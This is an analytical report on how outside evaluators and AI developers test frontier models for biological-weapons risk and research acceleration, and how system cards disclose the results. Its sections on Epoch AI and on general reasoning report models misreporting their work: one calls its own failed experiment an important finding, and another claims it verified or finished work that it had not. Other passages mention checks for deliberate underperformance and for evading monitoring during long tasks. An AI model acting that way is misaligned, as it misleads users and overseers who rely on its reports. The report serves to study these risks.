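When an outside evaluator gets deeper access, readers can end up with less evidence to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more internal information than it does in a pre-release test, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published its main conclusions about risk freely. Even so, readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted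 evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

### SecureBio on GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio tested Astra's biological knowledge and its ability to carry out long computing tasks, and had experts question the model directly. OpenAI published the results in the system card. Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen, and 57.7% on a revised version, also a record.

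OpenAI's figures for the virology test were 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong and 63.1% with refusals counted as right, so the model refused 7.3% of the questions. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would make OpenAI's score 55.8 / (100 − 7.3), or about 60%. The two organisations' scores then differ by a little over two points, even though they ran the test separately and perhaps on different snapshots, so SecureBio's result supports OpenAI's score, at least on this test.

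Astra scored lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists have (61.6% compared with 67.6%). On a third test, about work with pathogens of particular concern, the two models scored almost the same (65.9% and 66.5%).

The six-point fall on World-Class Bio is probably not due to random variation between runs. SecureBio repeats its tests at least ten times, and its margin of error for GPT-5.5 on the same test was 0.6 points. But SecureBio leaves out questions that a model refuses, so two models may be graded on different questions. In an extreme case, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the pathogen test and still outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. If Astra refused questions it would have got right, its score would fall even though it knew just as much.

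The biggest gain came on ReproBAIT, in which the model reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and must rebuild the tool by itself. The score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the performance reported in the paper. Across six tasks, Astra's helpful-only version averaged 83% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 69%. Rebuilding a tool is closer to what an expert might want from a general model than the prediction tasks are.

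In June, however, SecureBio had reported an average of 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol on ReproBAIT. The six tasks were presumably a harder selection or a later version. Comparing Astra's score with the June figure would show a gain of one point instead of 14. With only six tasks, a single task could also account for the whole difference, for example if Sol scored 0% on it and Astra scored 84%.

Astra's two versions were also the first models in SecureBio's tests to produce "designable" proteins (roughly, ones that software expects to fold as intended) within the time and computing limits. Together, the results suggest that Astra knew about as much biology as its predecessor but was better at long computing jobs. That fits OpenAI's finding that Astra's score for predicting virus shells had hardly changed, and its decision to keep the model at High.

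### METR on Mythos 5.2

METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", meaning tasks whose results can be checked. It relied mainly on the model's strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and a researcher interview. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a public competition in which entrants change a training program so that a small language model reaches a set quality as quickly as possible. A clock and a quality test determine the result.

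So METR's own measurements support only part of the conclusion. The conclusion is still believable, because Fable 5.2 also clearly beat Fable 5.1 on other companies' benchmarks, such as FrontierCode 2.0. Several of the achievements that Anthropic advertised at launch are also easy to verify, such as a computer-checked proof.

METR was less sure about AI R&D as a whole. It thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate this work, but said it was uncertain. Much of the work can't be verified in the same way, because a researcher has to decide what to investigate before there is any result to check. In June, METR had seen the earlier Mythos 5 make such decisions badly on an open-ended research task, misjudging which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

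METR's uncertainty also reflects a shortage of tests. It usually measures a model by the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set any upper limit on the model's ability. To do so, it would have needed more hard tasks, which take time to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also state in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

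This probably explains why METR now relies so heavily on information from Anthropic, and that reliance complicates Anthropic's use of the results. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that METR's external testing was consistent with Anthropic's own view that AI was speeding up its research in line with existing trends. METR's assessment of that model drew mainly on Anthropic's answers and its 212 benchmark scores, so some agreement was to be expected, though readers could easily mistake it for a second, independent measurement. METR would have added more by finding something in the scores that Anthropic had missed.

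### Testing a model that is already on sale

After release, anyone can test a model without signing an agreement, and the developer cannot edit the results. The drawback is that the safeguards are now on. When Fable 5 came out in June, most evaluators used Anthropic's programming interface, where they had to set up the fallback themselves. In Claude Code the fallback was automatic, but the switch was recorded only in a separate log entry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says testers had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what a customer would get. The same choice led to Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5.1. Testers could not test Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

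### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do. The tasks fall into five categories and include designing graphics, planning research projects, running pilot experiments and analysing data. The models have to gather the background information and use the tools themselves. Epoch AI grades the results by hand against a list of the requirements it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

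*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but put so much into a chart that the message was lost.

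Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that the model saved 65% of the time, because it may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. For instance, it might list promising research directions but not propose an experiment that anyone could run. Somebody also has to find the mistakes, which can take nearly as long as doing the work.

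Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in a second round in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level that Epoch AI expects of a contractor. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings.

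The models also preferred their own output over better work by people. This is a good reason to grade by hand and to be wary of benchmarks with AI judges, such as AA-Briefcase.

The result "none on any task" is less damning than it sounds. Before publishing the October results, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the best models will keep failing all the tasks that remain. The averages are more informative about progress, but they are also limited because one small research organisation set the standard, and part of that standard is its house style.

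### Why GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 tie on one measure and not another

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Their predecessors were also close, with GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, and those two tied on Epoch AI's own work. Assuming the tasks and grading had not changed much, the gap on that work in November comes from Fable 5.2 doing much better than Fable 5.1, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as GPT-6 Astra.

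One likely reason is the mix of subjects in the index. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found that GPT-6 Astra owed its lead to mathematics. It trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167. An organisation that writes code and reports but doesn't prove theorems would benefit little from the lead in mathematics. The other reason may be that a program can score most benchmarks, while Epoch AI's graders also penalise a cluttered chart or a misread result.

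Another outside test produced the opposite ranking. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they also found it weak at software engineering. Their benchmark, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, trading and law. They deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate. Both rankings could be right, and a law firm and a research institute could reasonably buy different models. Both tests would support Anthropic's claim about coding better than a claim that Fable 5.2 is the best model at everything.

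The outside evaluators agree more closely about what models are bad at. METR saw models make poor choices in open-ended AI research, and Epoch AI saw the same in its own projects. SecureBio's biologists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. Anthropic's specialists had reported much the same about Mythos 5.2's research plans. The four groups used different tasks, and two tested models from different companies than the others did, so one badly designed test is unlikely to explain the weakness.

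### Short access and no power over the release

In a week or two, evaluators can run a set of prepared tests, but they can't learn how to get the most out of an unfamiliar model. As in the 16-hour expert exercises, they may miss capabilities that the model has. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had too little time with GPT-6 Astra to complete its tests of whether the model could evade monitoring during long tasks. It therefore made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall.

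The scope of the agreement matters just as much. METR's unpaid work for Anthropic covers AI R&D. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR stated that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds and had not assessed the model's alignment. METR's name in a system card therefore doesn't show that anyone outside the company has checked the judgement on biological weapons.

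Outside evaluators can't stop a release. SecureBio describes its role as helping developers understand and reduce risks, and the developer decides what to do with the advice. But evaluators can publish their findings, and a bad result puts some pressure on the developer to fix the problem, though much less than a rule would. After OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of organisations, SecureBio tested the model's biology safeguards and found that it refused 66% of high-risk requests, while the best systems refused more than 90%. Customers could not have learned this from a benchmark table, and OpenAI's competitors could have used it against the company.

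Outside evaluators can also compare different companies' models under the same conditions, which is seldom possible with the developers' own tables and biology tests. SecureBio gives Claude and GPT models the same virology questions and treats refusals the same way. Epoch AI gave six models the same assignments and marked their work against the same list.

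## What release documents disclose and leave out

Someone outside the company who wants to check a judgement like "below CB-2" has to rely mainly on the release documents. They need details that most readers would skip, such as which version of the model each test used and how many experts gave an opinion.

Developers publish more about their assessments now than they did in early 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring without a model card, although it had promised at a summit in Seoul a year earlier to report its models' capabilities and risks. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the card was "forthcoming", but it still hadn't appeared a week later. When Google did publish a card, an AI governance expert found it meagre, Fortune reported. Fortune also reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it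 was "not a frontier model".

### Comparing the release reports

The table applies six checks to the biology and chemistry results in two system cards from September 2026.

| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Scores with and without refusals | mostly one score per test | both, on the written tests |
| Expert baselines | on two of five automated tests | on all four written tests, but not on the three newest prediction tests |
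| Result that would cross a threshold | a "notable" level for each automated test, none for CB-2 itself | an indicative threshold for each test |
| Helpful-only model | yes, an earlier snapshot | yes, on several tests |
| Outside testers | outside experts took part, but no separate assessment | SecureBio tested the model, and OpenAI published the results |
| Published on release day | yes | yes |

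The difference in the first row affects how well readers can interpret the scores. OpenAI's readers can recalculate a score under whichever rule for refusals they prefer. Anthropic states that "several scores" came from the helpful-only snapshot but does not mark which, and earlier in the same chapter it states that all the evaluations used the final snapshot. The inconsistency is probably a drafting error, but it leaves readers unsure whether refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test.

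Anthropic makes a similar slip about baselines. Its overview of the tests describes the virus-shell task as a comparison with "public tools and expert baselines", but the caption under the results says that no human baseline exists.

Anthropic handled another change well: when it updated its software for the virology test, it published scores from both versions. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. If it had replaced the old scores without comment, readers might have concluded that Opus 5 was worse at virology than they had thought.

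The third row is the weakest part of Anthropic's card. Mythos 5.1 reached the "notable" level on four of the five automated tests, and Anthropic still placed it below CB-2. Readers therefore can't tell what results would have been enough. Mowshowitz made the same complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card, asking "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". OpenAI's numerical thresholds are easier to check, though OpenAI treats them as indications and also weighs other evidence.

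Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says the company publishes its full results in safety reports and summarises them in model cards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 12 pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including sections on independent outside testing and on whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. The biology section of Anthropic's card has no equivalent section on outside testing, although the card describes such testing for AI research and cybersecurity. In its report on the previous generation, Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it uses published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement to estimate the harm a model might add. It called these estimates "highly uncertain".

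A safety report may not cover the model that a reader has seen in a comparison table. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, presented Google's safety work on Argon. Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced what Google calls its strongest model. Anthropic's November table compares Fable 5.2 with Carbon, so the Argon report is about a different Google model from the one in that table.

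Developers publish these documents on release day, so they find some mistakes only afterwards. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had come out earlier that month. The summary had called the alignment risk "low", while the relevant chapter called it "very low". The card had also described a change to how one benchmark was graded, but Anthropic hadn't yet made that change when it produced the published scores. Both corrections appear in a dated list at the front of the card, which is worth checking before citing a score.

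### STREAM and other outside standards

In 2025 McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a much longer checklist. The name stands for Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. They argued that developers' reports on chemical and biological tests often gave too little information for outsiders to vouch for the tests' quality. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories:

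- which threat the test relates to, and what result would be concerning
- how the testers built and graded the test
- which version of the model they tested, and how they got the best performance from it
- how the model scored, and how uncertain the score is
- how people scored, and who those people were
- what the developer concluded from the results.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their reporting standard with examples of good reports. Developers can use the standard while writing a report, and outsiders can use it to grade the finished report. McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise the standard as testing methods improve.

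*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had useful details that the other two lacked, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others. All three were weak on examples of the test material and on the exact conditions under which the model was tested. The reports predate the standard, so the comparison describes ordinary practice at the time and can't show whether developers have since followed it.

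Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card describes some of its biology tests more fully than others. For the virus-shell task, it lists the time limit (24 hours), the hardware, the number of tokens (two million) and the number of attempts (eight per condition). For the older virology tests, it refers readers to earlier system cards. It gives 0.80 as the notable score on two long virology tasks but doesn't explain there why 0.80 is the right level, which matters because Mythos 5.1 scored only 0.81 on the first task, though it scored 0.87 on the second.

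STREAM's first version covers benchmarks, while Anthropic's CB-2 judgement depends mostly on people's opinions of work done with the model. A developer could therefore meet all 28 STREAM criteria and still disclose little about the deciding evidence.

Some indices compare more companies in less depth. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* covered seven developers' reporting on biology and chemistry testing. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, rated Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed. It found no report of such testing for DeepSeek's R1.

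The institute credited Anthropic with at least ten evaluations across 16 pages. The Mythos 5.1 card gives the subject about the same space but lists only seven kinds of evaluation. The newer card would score lower on an index that counted evaluations, even though its RNA design task, which had 57 human participants, is probably more informative than several of the older tests.

### An outside review of the CB-2 judgement

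In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence behind Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the CB-2 threshold, but they objected to how Anthropic had reached that conclusion. They also warned that the same level of testing would be too shallow for more powerful models.

The first objection was that the decision depended too much on the subjective opinions of a few people, perhaps fewer than ten experts. The number is uncertain because the reporting is incomplete. In its text, Anthropic makes clear that three chemistry experts rated the model, but for biology it gives a median rating without the number of raters. A chart shows one dot per rating, so readers can count the dots.

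This objection is strong because most of the reasons for staying below CB-2 came from these people. They found that the model had few original ideas, judged strategy poorly and sometimes misrepresented the conclusions of papers it cited. The automated tests, on which the model did well, could not have shown most of this. However, experts had reported similar weaknesses in Mythos 5, so it is less likely that a few unusual opinions decided the outcome.

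The reviewers also doubted that such exercises could keep up with faster releases. They noted that Anthropic had introduced no new automated CB-2 test since at least 28 May, and wanted the company to recruit more experts and develop automated tests of the hardest steps.

The reviewers also objected to the computing budget for the RNA task, which gave the model a million tokens per attempt while people had two to three hours. They estimated that the tokens cost $50, that a research scientist in this field earns $150 to $250 an hour, and that people therefore received two to ten times the resources the model did. Based on those prices alone, the ratio would be higher, because two to three hours of a scientist's time would cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens.

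The objection to the $50 limit is sound for judging misuse risk, because a well-resourced team would spend more. Equal spending isn't the only fair way to compare a person with a model, however. Anthropic's results suggest that the limit matters, since Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when it had 24 hours, two million tokens and graded reports from earlier attempts. Some of that improvement must have come from the earlier reports, so the effect of the budget alone is unknown. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how scores change with it, or justify the current limit.

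A higher RNA score would probably not have changed the decision, because Anthropic already accepts that the model matches top performers on this task. But it might have raised the model's average above the best human participant's score, the second of Anthropic's two notable levels.

The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of outside assessment. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other risks, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks. METR tested the model under an agreement that covered only AI research and development. Outside organisations contributed to the biology evidence, but none published its own view on whether the model had crossed CB-2. Dyno, for example, graded the RNA designs, and Frontier Design ran the crop exercise.

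The gap may be partly in the reporting. Anthropic says in general terms that outside evaluators test versions of its models and that their input contributes to its decisions on the major risk areas. Some of that testing could have covered biology. If it did, a sentence naming the evaluator and its conclusion would have answered much of the objection.

The reviewers proposed letting an outside assessor see all the unpublished data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. SecureBio had described this kind of assessment in a report on one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can also request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 edition and thought it should for the next.

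Anthropic's later cards partly addressed the first objection. Nine participants in the Mythos 5.1 exercise were asked whether they could have done the task without the model. The Mythos 5.2 exercise had 16 participants in each of two scenarios, though Anthropic may have planned it before the review appeared. Outside assessment shows less sign of change. The summary of Anthropic's 22 September card for Opus 5.5 mentions outside testing for AI research but not for biology. For Mythos 5.2, METR again assessed only AI research and development.

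### What the law requires at release

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time it releases such a model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part.

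These duties are much lighter than STREAM's. The law doesn't require human baselines, scores from the model without safeguards, or a statement of what result would have crossed a threshold. A developer that used no outside evaluators for biology can comply by reporting that fact. Because the law defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, a developer that achieved the same capability with less computation would have no duty to report.

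New York's RAISE Act will add little for most readers of system cards, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so none of the 2026 models discussed here had to meet it at release.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They must normally have independent evaluators test for each major risk, including biological weapons, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta announced in July 2025 that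 it would not sign, but the Act still applies to it.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories need to publish only a summary, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. European regulators may therefore already have answers to some of the reviewers' questions about Mythos 5.1.

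### Reasons for withholding detail

The best reason to leave something out of a system card is that it could help somebody cause harm. A transcript of an expert questioning the model about a dangerous biological agent might contain advice that the safeguards are meant to block. A detailed account of the errors in the model's plan could help a reader correct them. Even a list of the scenarios that experts found most feasible would be useful to someone planning an attack.

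Secrecy also protects tests such as the RNA task and OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions from contamination. But outsiders can't check a secret answer key for mistakes, as they did with Humanity's Last Exam, where they found many. Publishing a few harmless sample questions would partly solve this without giving away the test.

Some omissions protect a developer's business. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is public only in redacted form, and many of the redacted figures concern how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Those figures could help competitors but would be of little use to someone trying to make a weapon.

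None of these reasons applies to most of the gaps in the Mythos 5.1 card. A malicious reader gains nothing from learning an outside assessor's name, how many biologists rated the model, which snapshot produced each score or why the RNA budget was a million tokens. Anthropic could add all of this in a page or two.

The missing CB-2 criterion is a harder case, because a precise description of the performance that would count as replacing a world-leading specialist might reveal the steps where specialists matter most. A developer could also be tempted to train a model to stay just under a published number. But Anthropic could describe the criterion in terms of its harmless exercises, for example by stating the feasibility score that would make it reconsider. Readers could then see whether existing scores were close to that threshold. As of the Mythos 5.2 card, no report had scored above 3 out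 of 10.

Where publishing a detail would be dangerous, developers can share it with a few people in confidence. Several already share test details with government AI safety institutes, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes. The public benefits more if the recipient can publish a conclusion and state whether any redaction affects it, as METR did in its October assessment of AI research at Anthropic. California's law requires less. A developer that redacts a required document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years.

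## How capability results become a judgement of misuse risk

A developer has to use all these results to make a yes-or-no decision about whether a model gets stronger safeguards. Anthropic based its first safety policy, in September 2023, on if-then commitments, under which a model that crosses a threshold gets stronger safeguards. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is the hard part, and OpenAI and Anthropic do it differently.

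### OpenAI's count for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI set an indicative threshold for each of its four written biology tests, and GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of them. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat the model as High, though further laboratory studies could lead it to revise that decision.

OpenAI doesn't say how many passes are enough under this rule. The number matters because one of the three passes depends on counting refusals as correct answers, and two come from tests that OpenAI may retire. If it does, two results would remain: Astra is above the threshold for virology troubleshooting and below the one for fixing published protocols. One pass and one failure wouldn't decide the matter, so OpenAI would need new tests or other grounds for its decision.

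Astra was below the Critical threshold on all four current tests. OpenAI decided that the model did not need to be treated as Critical but should keep its High safeguards. OpenAI has also trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk, refusing them a broader range of requests that could be used for good or harm.

OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, extra training or longer runs might bring out more. A low score is also weaker evidence of low capability if a model can underperform undetected.

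### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

Anthropic judges misuse risk from the evidence as a whole, not from the number of tests a model passes. Its specialists write up the tests and expert exercises together, collect comments from colleagues and send everything to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision.

Anthropic's judgement on CB-1 depended mostly on its starting assumption that Mythos 5 had reached the threshold. The company found it difficult to say with full confidence whether the model had done so, but would have needed compelling evidence to place it below the threshold. One reason was that Mythos 5 was generally stronger than earlier models for which Anthropic had been unable to rule CB-1 out. The safeguards for CB-1 also already existed, including filters, rewards for people who report ways around them, and security against theft of the model. Applying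 them to Mythos 5 unnecessarily would therefore have added little to what Anthropic was already doing.

For CB-2 the assumption was the opposite, and the evidence had to show that the model could replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic considered this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". As evidence for CB-2, it listed the crop-protection exercise, the virus-shell predictions and the opinions of experts who had put questions to the model. Several of those experts said independently that the model had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

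The strongest evidence against CB-2 was that the model rarely produced original ideas and had poor strategic judgement. It sometimes carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. Anthropic also couldn't test whether any of the model's biological designs would work.

Anthropic discounted the good results for two further reasons. The first was that, in its experience, mainly with software, models do less well in real work than on well-defined tests. This is a fair reason, and it is consistent with maintainers' rejection of about half of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The second was that people needed a lot of skill, both in science and in using language models, to get the best out of Mythos 5. This is less convincing for CB-2, because the threshold concerns a well-resourced team, which could hire people with those skills.

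The outcome also depended on the wording of the threshold. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams working on a novel biological weapon and materially increase their chances of success. That might have met a threshold based on helping such a team, but CB-2 requires the model to replace the team's scarcest member. The contents list of Anthropic's August risk report includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz objected that the new version considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts and ignores other ways it could help. The objection is a good one because a team that already has its specialist could still benefit from working several times faster.

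Anthropic reached the same conclusion, "with some uncertainty", about Mythos 5.1 in September, according to its card, and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. In November it also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2.

### Rule or judgement

Outsiders can check a numerical rule. If OpenAI had announced that passing three of its four written tests meant a High rating, anyone could have confirmed the decision from the published scores, and the company would have found it awkward to change the rule after seeing them. But the rule would depend on the quality of the tests. Each covers a narrow skill, and some of the thresholds come from a dozen or so scientists. Counting passes also treats a pass by one point the same as a pass by 25.

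An overall judgement can take account of anything, including doubts about the tests themselves. Mythos 5 beat a simple program at predicting virus shells, but every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 had done the same, so placing it above CB-2 on that result alone would have been a mistake. The drawback is that nobody outside the company can tell how close the decision was. Mowshowitz described the process as "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe", although he thinks the resulting decisions are mostly good.

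His main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't say what result would cross the threshold. Suppose the best research plan from the next expert exercise scores 5 out of 10 for feasibility, when no plan so far has scored above 3. Anthropic could reasonably call that either a warning or a modest improvement. Its staff would have to decide just before a release, when the company has a strong interest in calling it modest.

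In practice, the two companies differ less than this contrast implies. OpenAI calls its thresholds indicative and considers other evidence, while Anthropic publishes a "notable" level for each of its automated tests. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold if a harmless model technically crosses it, and to act on a risky model even if it falls short. He would prefer companies to honour the thresholds as written, even when that seems unnecessary, because a commitment is of little use if companies change it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

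### Why coding and reasoning count

A model can become more dangerous in biology without learning more biology, for example by getting better at running specialist software. Thousands of researchers use programs that predict how a protein will behave or propose new proteins, but these programs normally need an expert to set them up, prepare the data and interpret the output.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, tested whether AI agents could take over some of this work. It used seven models, some open-weight (free for anyone to download and run) and some closed (available only through their developers). Many scored around 80% when asked which program performs a given function, such as designing a protein. They all did worse on questions set in a realistic research project. Refusals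 by the closed models explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

The agents then had to operate two programs, which meant navigating the code, recognising what information they needed and carrying out a basic task. In one harmless task, they used a protein design program to redesign green fluorescent protein, a glowing protein that biologists use as a marker. The agents could often do such tasks, but most couldn't do them every time.

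When the agents failed, they had often mishandled data or made mistakes while working unsupervised. Giving them more biological information in the instructions did not reliably help. A better coding model would avoid this kind of failure. Lee and colleagues tested only the first steps of using such software, on simple tasks, so their results don't show that an agent could complete a difficult design. But they do make it risky to treat progress in coding as irrelevant to biology. SecureBio's results for Astra support the same caution, since the model had improved at rebuilding biological AI tools while its knowledge of biology had hardly changed.

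General reasoning matters for a similar reason. Poor strategic judgement helped to keep Mythos 5 below CB-2, but it isn't specific to biology, and Anthropic saw something like it when its own engineers used the model. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version, the company found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In one case, the model told a user that it had verified a rebuilt revenue report "end-to-end", but the report failed as soon as the user ran it.

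Small improvements in how often a model catches and fixes its own mistakes could have large effects on a long project. Suppose a project has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the model learns to catch and fix half of its mistakes, each step succeeds 95% of the time and the chance for the whole project rises to about 36%, with no change in the model's knowledge.

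Some of the improvement may not require a new model. Anthropic expects a better harness and better prompting could probably reduce two of the faults its experts found: invented citations and a tendency to forget earlier constraints during long sessions. A model could therefore become more useful for misuse after its developer has finished testing it.

### Does dangerous knowledge rise with general ability?

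If dangerous knowledge rose in step with general ability, developers could detect it with a general benchmark alone, which could save them some work. Three Claude models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which excludes questions about weapons of mass destruction, can be compared with their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test in the June system card.

| | Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Virology Capabilities Test |
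|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 47% |
| Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 57% |
| Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 56% |

The two models that did much better on the exam also did much better on virology. This is expected, because the knowledge that makes virology dangerous is mostly ordinary biology, which a model learns from the same papers and textbooks. A developer would find it hard to train a model that excels at general science but knows nothing useful for misuse.

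A model's general capability is too loosely linked to its dangerous knowledge to replace separate tests. Opus 4.8 completed more office tasks than Opus 4.7 on OSWorld 2.0, but scored 47% on the virology test, compared with 50% for the older model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra had almost the same virus-shell score. General progress over several generations is a good reason to expect more dangerous knowledge, but it is weak evidence of whether any one release has crossed a threshold.

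Anthropic used general ability in roughly this way when it placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 by default. That is reasonable as a precaution, but general ability would be a poor reason to declare a model safe.

### Materials, equipment and practical skill

Someone misusing a language model also needs a laboratory, materials and the practical skill to use them, none of which the model supplies. In the 2025 trial with beginners, the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, but only four of the 77 people who used models completed the three central tasks. When Anthropic had five teams of non-specialists plan with Mythos 5, they reported that it helped least with acquisition and production. In Anthropic's chemistry exercises, problems of physics and scale came up that the model couldn't solve.

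Physical limits slow down legitimate work too. For its August risk report, Anthropic asked how much language models were speeding up biotechnology. According to Mowshowitz, the answer was that they were not yet affecting the development cycle much, partly because of physical bottlenecks. For example, cells still take days to grow, however quickly a model can propose experiments.

This argument is strong for beginners but weaker for the teams that CB-2 describes, which already have laboratories and trained staff. Mowshowitz also points out that different people lack different things. Someone who lacks only one piece of knowledge might get it from a single conversation, however bad the model is at strategy.

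Anthropic's August report tried to put numbers on the whole chain of events for novel weapons. As Mowshowitz relays them, the company estimated:

- a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced actor makes a serious attempt
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

Multiplying the high ends gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500 for each actor. The low ends give 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's totals run from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20,000 per decade, which matches these figures if there are ten such actors. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so the estimate is useful mainly for seeing how a model's capability affects the risk. Capability directly affects the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a model doubled that chance and changed nothing else, the total risk would double, from 1 in 50 to 1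 in 25 at the high end.

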